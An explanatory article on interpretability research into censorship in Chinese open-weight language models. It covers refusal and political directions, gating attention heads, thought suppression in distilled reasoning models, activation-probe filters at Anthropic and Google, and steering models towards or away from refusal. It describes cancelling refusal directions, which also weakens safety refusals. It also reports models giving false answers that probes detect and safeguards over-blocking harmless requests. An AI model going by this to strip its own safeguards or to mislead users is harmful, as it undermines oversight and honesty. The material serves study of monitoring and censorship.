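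The results for the other four models rule out a single direction for everything the model should refuse. They don't show that the developers deliberately kept politics and safety apart, because nearly perpendicular directions are normal in a space this large. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, positive or negative.

Perpendicular directions also don't guarantee independent behaviour, because later blocks can combine signals that were separate earlier. Frank suspects something like this happens in Qwen3-8B, where cancelling the safety direction weakened political censorship even though the two directions were nearly perpendicular, but the model still refused or evaded the question in 58% of 48 answers. Removing the political direction might also weaken safety refusals, which would matter more for safety. The panel of 32 answers didn't test this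 because it contained only political questions. A test would need to ask a model without its political direction for dangerous information, such as how to make a bomb.

The estimates are sensitive to the number of prompts. When Frank first computed the safety direction from eight pairs of prompts, the cosine for Yi was 0.83, but with 120 pairs it was 0.06. For GLM-4-9B, it rose from −0.11 to 0.93. Frank now recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs for the safety direction but still computes the political direction from 24. When Frank recomputed the political direction from random selections of those prompts, it hardly changed in Qwen3-8B but shifted considerably in Phi-4-mini and GLM-4-9B.

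Directions also don't carry over from one model to another. The political direction from Qwen3-8B had a cosine of 0.004 with the one in GLM-4-9B, and applying it there reduced refusals only from five to four out of 48. This is expected, because nothing in separate training makes two models arrange their internal numbers in the same way. Anyone who wants to use a subject's direction to censor it, or to remove the censorship, therefore has to repeat the work for every model.

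### Looking for the switch

If routing is a separate stage, some part of the model has to carry it out. In a follow-up paper, Frank looks for this part among the attention heads, the components in each block that bring in information from other tokens. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 attention heads.

Frank narrowed these down to ten candidate heads and then swapped their activations between sensitive prompts and matched controls, one head at a time. If a head helps to trigger the restriction, giving it the activation from a harmless prompt should make the model treat a sensitive prompt a little more like a harmless one, and the reverse swap should have the opposite effect. A head in layer 17 did best of the ten on both tests. It drew mainly on the sensitive word in sensitive prompts and on punctuation in the controls. Frank calls this head a gate and describes several later heads as amplifiers, which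 strengthen the signal towards refusal.

The effects are statistically clear but very small. With 120 pairs of prompts, the swaps moved the model's output by 1.1% of the gap between sensitive and harmless prompts in one direction and by 0.3% in the other. None of 10,000 simulations of pure chance matched the result. Switching the gate off also weakened the contributions of five of the six later heads that Frank checked. Phi-4-mini and Google's Gemma-2-2B showed a similar sequence, with the gate in a different place.

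Disabling the gate or groups of attention heads did not fully stop the models from refusing. Phi-4-mini refused all 30 test prompts both before and after Frank disabled its gate. Disabling 26 heads across several layers reduced the refusals to 18. In Gemma-2-2B, disabling a whole group of heads reduced them only from 30 to 29. The gate appears to start a process that many other components help carry out, including some that are not attention heads.

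This structure may be more distributed in larger models. Frank compared a smaller and a larger version of each of four model families, and in all four the most influential single head had less effect in the larger version. The largest model compared had 72 billion parameters, but Frank ran the full analysis only on models of about 2 to 8 billion, so it is uncertain how well the details apply to the much larger models behind commercial chatbots.

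### Answers without reasoning

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives researchers another way to see how a model handles a restricted subject. Cyberey and Evans studied three reasoning models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. They gave the models 1,455 prompts that are politically sensitive in China, 513 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones. The models often left the reasoning section empty and went straight to the answer, which Cyberey and Evans call "thought suppression". The table shows how often this happened.

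| Size of distilled model | Politically sensitive prompts | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 59.8% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 7 billion parameters | 75.3% | 5.1% | 2.4% |
| 32 billion parameters | 74.8% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

The models thus seem to have handled political and harmful prompts differently. The largest model reasoned first in about 90% of its refusals of harmful prompts. In one example from these models, the reasoning includes a statement that the request may violate guidelines. When the largest model refused politically sensitive prompts, it skipped the reasoning about 95% of the time. This is a different kind of evidence from Frank's, but it fits Frank's finding that political and safety directions are mostly separate.

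The models did not always refuse when they skipped their reasoning. Depending on the model, 33% to 44% of the sensitive prompts received an answer without reasoning or the usual refusal phrases. Many of these answers followed the Chinese government's position. The models tended to refuse prompts about controversial historical events and criticism of leaders, and more often answered without reasoning when prompts concerned challenges to China's sovereignty, such as Taiwanese independence. They may therefore have learned different policies for different political subjects.

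Cyberey and Evans suggest that DeepSeek gave political restrictions priority over safety. The experiment can't establish that, because nobody outside the company knows how it chose its training examples. A simpler explanation is that R1 gave short stock answers to these questions and the distilled models learned to imitate them. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, on which DeepSeek built the distilled versions, may also have contributed.

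The percentages are also likely higher than they would be for ordinary political questions. One of the two collections of sensitive prompts consists of questions that its creators selected because an earlier Qwen model had refused them. That makes it useful for studying how censorship works, but it doesn't represent what people ask very well.

The first token after the marker that opens the reasoning section shows whether the model will skip its reasoning. The model writes either a single line break and starts to reason, or a double line break and closes the section. Cyberey and Evans used the probabilities of these two tokens to compute a direction for thought suppression in the 7-billion-parameter model. Sensitive prompts had the highest average score along this direction, followed by harmful and then harmless ones. Shifting the activations in the opposite direction made the model reason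 again.

### Do censored models still know the facts?

The false answer about Liu Xiaobo did not show whether the model was withholding the facts or had never learned them. If an open-weight model is withholding facts, anyone who can modify it may be able to recover them.

Several experiments suggest that censored models often retain the knowledge they are trained to censor. The simplest requires no access to the activations. Frank found that Zhipu's GLM-Z1-9B gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 sensitive prompts in English, including provocative ones about Tiananmen. When asked in Chinese, the same model refused questions about Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship. Since the same parameters produced both sets of responses, they must have contained the facts even when the model refused.

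The pseudonymous write-up on Qwen3.5-9B similarly compares two stages of training. It reports that the base version, which Alibaba released without later fine-tuning, completed texts about Tiananmen and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned, with accurate information. If so, the restriction came from fine-tuning rather than from gaps in the pretraining data.

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) chose censored Chinese models because they seem to hide knowledge. Researchers who test methods for detecting lies usually have to train a model to lie first, and the result may not resemble dishonesty that arises in practice. Qwen3 models frequently make false statements about Falun Gong or the Tiananmen protests without researchers training them to, and only occasionally answer correctly. Frank reports that Casademunt and colleagues found that probes can detect the dishonest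 answers. This suggests that the activations contain some trace of the difference between what the model writes and what it represents as true.

After Cyberey and Evans weakened thought suppression, the distilled model generated a list of reasons why Tiananmen is taboo in China, including political suppression and government censorship. When asked about Taiwanese independence, its first answer was emphatic that Taiwan belongs to China. With moderate steering, the answer described the question as complicated, and with stronger steering it described Taiwan as an independent nation. This example is harder to interpret because Taiwan's status is disputed. The steering may have produced a new position instead of uncovering one already represented in the model.

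Recovery can also fail. Cancelling Qwen3-8B's political direction led to one accurate answer in 96, even though the model may well have learned the facts in pretraining. An intervention can fail because the knowledge is missing, because the restriction shares a direction with the knowledge, or because the intervention is too strong. So only a successful intervention is informative about what the model knows, and a person still has to check the answers because automated checks are unreliable for this purpose. In one comparison of 96 answers, Google's Gemini labelled 43 as politically evasive, and the human rater agreed on only 14 of them. Most of the other 29 were partly accurate answers or vague filler.

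Small samples add to the uncertainty. Frank also compared how often dozens of models censored questions about China and matching questions about the West. With eight prompts of each kind, Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, censored the questions about China more often, by 88 percentage points. With 32 prompts of each kind, the gap was nine points. Baidu's Ernie censored the questions about the West more often in the smaller test, by 50 points, but the questions about China more often in the larger one, by 74 points. The experiments on activations often use similarly few prompts, and both of Frank's papers are single-author preprints. The evidence that censored models can retain facts is fairly strong, because it comes from different methods and teams. The exact figures for how censorship is organised inside any one model are much less certain.

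## Can reading internal features detect forbidden subjects better than text filters?

Frank used probes to study models that were already censored. A company can also connect a probe to a working chatbot and block the answer when the probe's score is high. Anthropic and Google have built such filters to stop chatbots from helping with weapons and hacking. In their tests, the best probes were roughly as accurate as text classifiers and thousands of times cheaper to run.

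### How a probe becomes a filter

To train the probe, an engineer labels forbidden prompts 1 and permitted ones 0, and records the model's activations for them at one layer, often around the middle. A fitting program then looks for the weights that best reproduce the labels in this formula:

p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The x's are the numbers in the activation, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant that moves every score up or down. The logistic function σ converts the total to a value between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the prompt is forbidden.

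In the two-number picture from the first section, the program might learn weights of 0.6 and 0.8 and a constant of −5. The question about the killings of 1989, at (5, 5), then has a weighted sum of 7. Adding the constant gives 2, which the logistic function turns into 0.88. The question about the weather has a weighted sum of 2, which becomes −3 with the constant and 0.05 after the logistic function. The question about the student protest of 1919 has a weighted sum of 5.5, which becomes 0.5 and then 0.62.

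The engineer still has to choose a threshold. As with the cut-off in the first section, raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 would let through the question about 1919 but miss some vaguer ones about 1989. The choice depends on which mistakes the operator most wants to avoid. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind weighted these mistakes for a filter against cyberattacks. The company gave false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false alarms on harmless questions about computer security a weight of only 2. A censor more worried about the regulator than about annoying users could put most of the weight on misses, and the same probe would then block far more.

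Real prompts contain many tokens, each with its own activation, so the filter also has to combine their scores. Suppose that 20 tokens in a document of 1,000 concern the killings and score 7, while the rest score 2. The average is 2.1, far below the cut-off of 5, so the filter misses the passage. Using the highest score instead would catch it, but then a single misjudged token would cause a false alarm. Engineers often compromise by averaging the scores over short runs of tokens and using the highest average.

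Once the score passes the threshold, the operator can refuse the request, send it to a slower, more thorough classifier, or hand it to a different model.

### What a probe adds to a text filter

A keyword list meant to block discussion of the 1989 crackdown in Beijing might include "Tiananmen". It would block a tourist's question about when the square opens and miss a question about what the army did to the students in June 1989. A probe can do better because it uses the meaning the model has already computed, and differently worded questions about the same event tend to produce similar activations. A probe should also help across languages, but less reliably, since the direction for a concept can change from one language to another, so an engineer would probably need labelled examples in each language.

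A probe has less advantage over a separate text classifier than over a keyword list, because the classifier is usually a language model itself and can also recognise paraphrases. The chatbot computes its activations from the text, so they can't contain anything about the request that the text doesn't. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, proves that for any rule based on activations, some rule based on the text does at least as well. A probe can still work better in practice, because the equivalent text rule may take much more computation or many more examples to find.

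A probe needs far less computation than a separate classifier. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on all the layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many, because it has to process the whole text again. A censor with a long list of subjects could therefore run a hundred probes with very little computation.

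### Anthropic's filter against weapons

Anthropic's original system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate text classifiers. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

In the newer system, a probe first scores each exchange while Claude Sonnet 4.5 is writing, and sends about 5.5% of the traffic to a text classifier built from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe. Anthropic ran it on real traffic for a month starting in December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of requests.

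Cunningham and colleagues' comparison of four versions of the system shows that the probe does not account for all of the improvement from 0.38% to 0.05%, and that most of the probe's benefit is separate from this improvement.

| System | Added computing cost (original design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One text classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
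| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a text classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The version with the probe uses about an eighth as much compute as the least compute-intensive version without one, but refuses slightly more. The systems protected different Claude models, which may explain the small differences in refusals. Still, the table gives no reason to think the probe reduced over-blocking.

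Nearly all traffic is harmless, so a flag rate of 0.05% means the false-alarm rate can't have been much higher than that. But it doesn't show how many of the flagged requests were dangerous. If one request in 10,000 was dangerous, then even if the filter caught every one, only a fifth of the requests it flagged would have been dangerous.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get information about weapons. With a threshold that would refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the probe alone missed about 1.4% of the attempts. This was better than a very small text classifier and almost as good as the one built from Haiku 4.5. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone, because the two tended to make different mistakes. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers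 did. Precision matters most for these requests because they are closest to the forbidden subject.

### Google's filter against cyberattacks

Kramár and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared the probes with Gemini models instructed to classify the same prompts. The table shows some of the error rates, including those for the probe they selected for further experiments and for a plain probe that averages over all tokens.

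| Filter | False alarms: ordinary coding prompts | False alarms: harmless security questions | Missed attacks: short prompts | Missed attacks: very long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 13.4% |
| Plain averaging probe | 1.1% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% |

Across all the tests, weighted as above, the selected probe had an error of 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Flash and 2.2% for Pro. It cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. When the probe handled the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% to Flash, the error was lower than for either alone, although the margins of uncertainty are wide. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes that now protect public versions of Gemini.

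The selected probe raised false alarms on harmless security questions, such as how attackers got into the credit agency Equifax in 2017, almost ten times as often as on ordinary coding prompts. Even the 0.7% false alarm rate on ordinary prompts would be too high for a filter that blocked everything it flagged. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, only about 12% of the blocked prompts would be attacks. That is a good reason for both companies to use the probe to trigger a second classifier.

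### Long and unfamiliar text

The plain averaging probe missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts (mean length above 900,000 tokens) because the surrounding text diluted the signal. One probe that relied on the highest-scoring tokens missed none, but it raised false alarms on 82% of the harmless long prompts. The selected probe averages across ten tokens at a time, which kept both error rates at about 3% or less even though its training examples were all short.

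Probes can also fail on short text that differs from their training examples. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes for malicious prompts were more than 98% accurate on familiar datasets, but their accuracy fell by between 15 and 99 percentage points on unfamiliar ones. The probes seem to have learned surface patterns that happened to be correlated with the labels.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind nearly made the same mistake when they trained probes to recognise harmful intent. They noticed that question marks predicted harmlessness well, because all their harmful examples were instructions while some of the harmless ones were questions. After they removed such differences, a plain probe separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, even on new datasets. Similarly, if a censor's forbidden examples all came from angry posts, the resulting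 filter could detect anger rather than the forbidden subject.

Differences between models and datasets make it hard to say which result is typical. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested probes on three open-weight models, each time training on all but one dataset and testing on the one left out. Adding a short instruction to classify the message before reading the activations improved accuracy on unfamiliar attacks. On two datasets, the score of a probe on Llama 3.1 rose from about 80 to 90 out of 100, though the average gain was at most about four points. The meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign", except at strict thresholds. So the instruction gave the model little information about the rule, which the probe had to learn from the labelled examples.

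### When a good score hides a poor filter

These scores give the chance, out of 100, that a random forbidden prompt ranks above a random harmless one, so 50 is guesswork and 100 is perfect. But an operator has to pick one threshold, and a probe that ranks prompts well can still do badly at that threshold. Gao tested a monitor for high-stakes requests that used both text and activations. Its ranking score was 95.7, but it caught only 64% of the requests with a threshold set for 5% false alarms. In another test, a probe that predicted whether an AI agent would carry out a malicious instruction had a ranking score of 92 but caught none of the 38 cases at the 5% threshold.

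False alarms also add up over a conversation. If a filter has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless message, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten such messages is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. This assumes that the errors are independent, which they probably aren't in a real conversation. A user who asks one question about Chinese history is likely to ask another, so false alarms would be concentrated on fewer people.

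By Gao's formula, an operator needs at least 59 independent harmless examples to be 95% confident that a threshold's false-alarm rate is no higher than 5%, and about 3,000 to show that it is no higher than 0.1%. A large chatbot company can easily find 3,000 ordinary prompts, but it may not have 3,000 harmless prompts about the Chinese army.

The threshold can also become wrong when the company updates the chatbot. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept probes and thresholds fixed while they replaced the underlying model with a newer or further-trained version. In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 15%, while the ranking score barely moved. In our example, an update might add 2 to every score, which would keep the questions in the same order but push many harmless ones above the cut-off. Shire and Kim found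 a simple remedy that needs no new labels. The company runs a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and adjusts the threshold until the filter flags the intended share of them.

### Plain probes against sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder might make a better filter because its features are named, so the operator could pick the one for the forbidden subject and ignore whatever tends to accompany it. Smith and colleagues expected this to help with unfamiliar prompts. They trained plain probes and autoencoder probes on about 4,000 prompts for Google's Gemma 2 model and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources.

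The plain probe's ranking score on the new prompts was above 99.9. Probes that used a single autoencoder feature did much worse and couldn't fit the training examples. Probes that used about 20 features fit those examples but still did worse than the plain probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap for single features. Smith and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder may lose relevant information, or that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few features.

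*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, 2025) also found that adding autoencoder probes to simpler methods brought no consistent improvement. It covered the conditions in which the probes seemed most likely to help: few examples, rare subjects, unreliable labels and unfamiliar text. A political filter could face all four. Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, objects that most tests use clean, well-labelled data and may therefore underrate autoencoders in practice. That is possible, but Goodfire has a product to sell, and the paper's tests under difficult conditions already address part of the objection.

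In an online discussion of the DeepMind findings, the researcher Sam Marks argued that a probe used only to sort prompts shouldn't count as interpretability, because nobody uses the direction it finds. On that view, a censor needs access to the activations and a set of labels to filter text, but hardly any understanding of the model. Autoencoders could still help the censor check the labels, as they helped Smith and colleagues spot the question marks.

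### From weapons to politics

The method doesn't depend on the subject. Anthropic trains its classifiers on artificial examples based on written rules about weapons, and a company could do the same with rules about politics. Frank's probes recognised politically sensitive prompts even on subjects left out of their training, although they may partly have been detecting that a prompt was about China.

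The accuracy is less likely to carry over. Both companies chose fairly well-defined dangers, but Google's selected probe still flagged harmless security questions far more often than ordinary coding prompts. A censor who allows the official account of 1989 but forbids criticism of it would need a distinction at least as fine as the one between explaining an old cyberattack and planning a new one. A political filter with that probe's error rates on short attacks and harmless security questions would miss both of the reported Chinese quotas, which require refusing at least 95% of forbidden questions and at most 5% of permitted ones.

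Companies can also make a rule too broad. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards passed requests they classified as risky to a weaker model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" was enough to trigger the switch. According to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic had expected switches in fewer than 5% of sessions, and an immunologist triggered one with standard cancer terminology. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that by August the company had cut the blocks on biology by about 85%, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic hasn't published full technical details, so it is unclear whether a probe caused the over-blocking. But the size of the reduction suggests that much of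 it came from the company's choice of what to block.

Political rules are often vaguer than rules about weapons. Reviewers could agree fairly easily on whether a prompt asks about the killings of 1989, but much less easily on whether it "harms the nation's image", which the Chinese measures of 2023 also prohibit. Suppose two reviewers apply this rule to the same prompts and disagree on 20% of them. On each of those, a filter can match only one reviewer, so its average agreement with the two can't exceed 90%. This limit applies to a probe, a text classifier or a human censor. Smith and colleagues raise the possibility that "harmful intent" may similarly depend on the values of whoever writes the labels, although they note that this would make the plain probe's success surprising.

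Political targets also change quickly. A scandal or a protest can make a name sensitive overnight, when hardly any examples exist. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi (2026) found that this need not be a serious obstacle. In tests on spam and dishonesty, probes with one to ten positive examples generally did better when they also had many negative ones, and larger models needed fewer positive examples. A censor could therefore build a first filter soon after an event. Finding out what else it blocks would take longer, because someone would have to write and test harmless prompts close to the new subject.

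A change in the rule causes more work than a change in the model. If a government turns against a minister it used to praise, the filter would have to block some prompts that reviewers had labelled harmless. Resetting the threshold on the stored harmless prompts therefore wouldn't help, and the company would have to relabel them and fit a new probe.

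## Can steering block one subject and spare the rest?

A probe can flag a forbidden subject, but something else has to stop the answer. Steering can do this by moving the model's activations towards those that normally lead to a refusal. It is easy to make a model refuse more this way, but much harder to confine the refusals to one subject. The most selective results so far come from combining steering with a kind of probe.

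### How to push a model towards refusal

*AlphaSteer* (2025) describes the usual method. An engineer collects prompts that the model refuses and prompts that it answers, and records the activation at the last token of each, just before the model starts to write. Subtracting the average activation of the answered prompts from the average of the refused ones gives a refusal direction. While the model writes, the program adds a multiple of this direction to the activations at one or more layers:

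h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, v is the refusal direction and α is the strength. An α above zero pushes the model towards refusing. Steering takes negligible computation, because the program only adds one list of numbers to another.

Suppose, in a new example with two numbers per prompt, that the answered prompts average (1, 1) and the refused ones average (5, 4). The difference is (4, 3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives a refusal direction of (0.8, 0.6). Assume for simplicity that the model refuses any prompt that scores above 4 along this direction. A bread recipe request at (1, 1) scores 1.4 and an election question at (3, 2) scores 3.6, so the model answers both. Adding the direction with α = 1 moves the election question to (3.8, 2.6), where it scores 4.6 and the model refuses it. The recipe request then scores 2.4, so the model still answers it. With α = 3,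 the recipe request scores 4.4 and the model refuses it too.

The addition raises every score by exactly α, so it can't change the order of the prompts. As α grows, the model first refuses the prompts that were already closest to refusal. If a question about how to kill a Python process had scored 3.8, the model would have refused it before refusing the question about the election. In this picture, steering is selective only if the model was already more reluctant to discuss the forbidden subject than anything else. Later blocks in a real model may reorder the prompts somewhat, but the operator doesn't control how.

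### What happens at full strength

Cyberey and Evans refine the method. They first estimate how likely the model is to refuse each prompt by checking its possible answers for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". They then give prompts with a clearer outcome more weight in the averages, and measure both averages from a neutral point, the mean activation of the prompts with an uncertain outcome. They call the result a refusal–compliance vector.

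They also apply the vector differently. Before adding it, the program removes whatever score the activation already has along it, so every prompt starts from zero and receives the same push. At full strength, requests for a bread recipe and a bomb recipe both end up with the score of a prompt that the model is almost certain to refuse.

Steering toward refusal also made models refuse ordinary requests. In each of the eight small models Cyberey and Evans tested, the average probability of refusal on 300 such requests was at most 3% before steering. With steering at full strength, it rose to 47% in Llama 2, 69% in Yi-1.5 and at least 93% in the other six, three of which refused practically everything. On safe prompts that look unsafe, it rose to between 64% and 100%.

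This experiment measured how much steering can change a model's behavior, and Cyberey and Evans weren't trying to spare any subject. They computed the vector from general collections of harmful and harmless requests, so it contains no information about which subject to block. Lower strengths have milder effects, but a censor who used this vector to suppress discussion of one massacre would still need another way to control when the model refuses.

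### Politics against everything else

García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) came closer to testing political censorship in *Refusal Steering*. They steered an open-weight Qwen model with 80 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning before it answers. All three work for the company Multiverse Computing and were evaluating their own method.

The researchers first needed a way to recognise refusals. Checking for stock phrases didn't work, because the model often responded to sensitive questions by giving a government-aligned account or changing the subject. They generated five answers to each prompt and used a second language model to classify them. It counted these indirect responses as refusals, so the study's refusal rates include many of them.

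The engineers then computed a direction from about 1,500 politically sensitive prompts, largely about China, and 3,700 others, including code, mathematics and everyday conversation. A plain difference of averages can pick up features that have little to do with refusal, so they adjusted it:

v is proportional to (Σ + λI)⁻¹(m₁ − m₀)

In this formula, m₁ and m₀ are the weighted average activations of the refused and answered prompts. Σ describes how the activations vary among the answered prompts, and λI is a small correction that keeps the calculation stable. Suppose m₁ − m₀ is (4, 3), and among the answered prompts the first number has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 1. The adjustment then gives roughly (4/4, 3/1), or (1, 3). The new direction relies mostly on the second number, because the first varies widely even among the answered prompts.

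García-Ferrero and colleagues added this direction at increasing strengths to make the model refuse more. They measured the effect on prompts about politics around the world, with questions such as whether Britain's National Health Service is collapsing, and on 100 random general prompts.

| Steering towards refusal | World politics refused | Effect on general prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | None |
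| Weaker | Nearly 50% | Minimal |
| Stronger | Up to 72% | Modest rise in refusals |
| Aiming for 100% | Close to the target | Model refuses most of them |

The direction is more selective than the one in the previous experiment, since doubling the refusals on politics had little visible effect elsewhere. But even the 72% setting let through more than a quarter of the political questions, while the reported Chinese quota allows a model to answer at most 5% of forbidden ones. The operator could meet that quota only by making the model nearly useless.

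An effect that looks "minimal" on 100 prompts could also be a serious problem in practice. If steering made the model refuse 3% of general prompts, a sample of 100 would still contain no such refusals about 5% of the time. In the earlier example of a service with 1,000 forbidden prompts in a million, raising the refusal rate on those from 25% to 50% would stop 250 more of them. If the rate on everything else rose by one percentage point, the model would also refuse 9,990 more harmless prompts.

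The test also doesn't show how the method would treat closely related subjects, such as questions about economic history or a novel set during a revolution, because random general prompts are mostly far from politics. A direction computed largely from prompts about China made the model refuse questions about British hospitals. That would suit an operator who wants a chatbot to avoid politics altogether, but the direction seems too general to block discussion of 1989 while allowing discussion of other protests.

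García-Ferrero and colleagues say that different training prompts could produce directions for specific subjects, or for evasion instead of open refusal, but their experiment on adding refusals doesn't test this. They also found that the refusal direction was spread widely across the activation. Its ten largest numbers made up only 1.9% of its total size, so an engineer can't isolate refusal by changing just a few numbers.

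The company's researchers also tried the opposite, reducing the large model's refusals on sensitive Chinese politics from 92% to 24%. That model still refused 99% of harmful requests, but two much smaller models also lost some of their safety refusals. The researchers conclude that a robust system for adding refusals would need carefully chosen training prompts or a gate that turns the steering on only for certain prompts.

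### Steering only when the subject comes up

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, had already built such a gate. Their method uses two directions. The behaviour vector, v, pushes the model towards refusal, as before. The condition vector, c, represents a kind of prompt, and determines whether the push happens at all:

h′ = h + g · αv

The gate g is 1 if the activation is similar enough to the condition vector and 0 otherwise. When g is 0, the formula leaves the activation unchanged.

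Lee and colleagues measure similarity by the angle between the activation and its projection on the condition vector. In the picture from the first section, the direction for the Tiananmen killings was (0.6, 0.8). The question about the killings, at (5, 5), has a similarity of 7 / √50, or 0.99, and the question about the weather in Beijing, at (2, 1), has a similarity of 2 / √5, or 0.89. A threshold of 0.95 separates the two. But if the question about the student protest of 1919 is at (4.5, 3.5), its similarity is 0.96, and the model refuses it by mistake. Raising the threshold to 0.98 spares that question, but as with any probe, a higher threshold can also miss questions about the killings.

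In the main experiment, the condition was harmfulness in general. Lee and colleagues generated 90 harmful prompts for each of 45 categories and paired them with harmless ones. An automatic search then picked the layer and threshold that best balanced missed and mistaken refusals. The researchers tested this setup on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones. The table shows refusal rates for three of the seven models.

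| Model | Harmful prompts: before | Harmful prompts: after | Harmless prompts: before | Harmless prompts: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| OLMo | 53.1% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

Gated steering raised Hermes 2 Pro's refusal rate by 64 percentage points on harmful prompts and by 1.4 points on harmless ones. Applying the same refusal vector without the gate made the models refuse harmless prompts indiscriminately.

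These rates would still be too high for a rare subject. On the service with 1,000 forbidden prompts in a million, only about 4% of Qwen's refusals would be correct. The harmless test prompts were also ordinary instructions, which are easier to tell from harmful ones than a question about pesticides is.

Lee and colleagues then tried narrower conditions. They rewrote each of 1,300 ordinary prompts in five versions, one each involving hate speech, legal opinions, sexual content, health advice and planning a crime. For each category, they computed a condition vector from 700 of its prompts, using the other categories as contrasts. They could make a model refuse prompts in one category, or combine conditions so that it refused prompts involving either hate speech or a legal opinion. Rules that added refusals in one category sometimes interfered with rules that removed them in another.

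An operator can also reverse the gate, so that the model refuses everything that doesn't match the condition. This would suit a medical chatbot, but also a state service limited to approved subjects. In tests, the reversed gate blocked even categories that weren't in the training data, such as gambling and financial advice. It worked better when the permitted subject was distinctive. Restricting a model to hate speech, for example, was more effective than restricting it to legal opinions, whose wording overlaps more with the other categories. A censor would face the same difficulty in separating one sensitive period of Chinese history from the next.

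The condition vector is a simple probe, so the gate has a probe's weaknesses. If the gate misclassifies a question about 1919 as one about 1989, the refusal vector will block a question that should have been answered. Once the gate opens, the program keeps adding the refusal vector for the rest of the answer, so a single error can affect more than one token.

A censor who only wants refusals therefore doesn't strictly need steering. They could connect the same probe to a fixed refusal message and get almost the same precision. Steering is more useful for changing how the model answers, since the probe can gate a vector for tone or viewpoint just as well as one for refusal.

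### Turning up a single feature

Sparse autoencoders seemed to offer a more precise way to steer, because an engineer could change the feature for refusal and leave thousands of others alone. The autoencoder converts the model's activation into features, the engineer sets the chosen feature to a fixed value, and the autoencoder converts the features back into an activation. The engineer then adds back the part of the original activation that the autoencoder didn't capture.

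O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, made an early attempt with Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They asked it how to make a Molotov cocktail and checked which of the autoencoder's 24,576 features were active as it refused. Fewer than 100 were active on at least two tokens. The researchers raised each of these in turn and selected the one that increased refusals most consistently. The table compares two settings of this feature with a hidden instruction telling the model to consider safety.

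| Method | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | General knowledge score | School mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Hidden instruction | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Feature set to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature set to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

Raising the feature made the model refuse more unsafe prompts, but also many more safe ones, and it made the model worse at unrelated tasks. At the higher setting, the mathematics score fell by more than half. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the knowledge and mathematics tests, so the lower scores came from wrong answers. On the multiple-choice questions, the steered model was much more likely to pick answer C.

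O'Brien and colleagues suggest that refusal features may be more deeply entangled with general ability than researchers had assumed. Their follow-up suggests that the problem extends beyond refusal features. When they raised a feature for Western philosophy instead, test scores could fall even further, and the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Forcing any feature to a high value on every token may give the later blocks activations they can't use properly, although the study didn't determine the cause.

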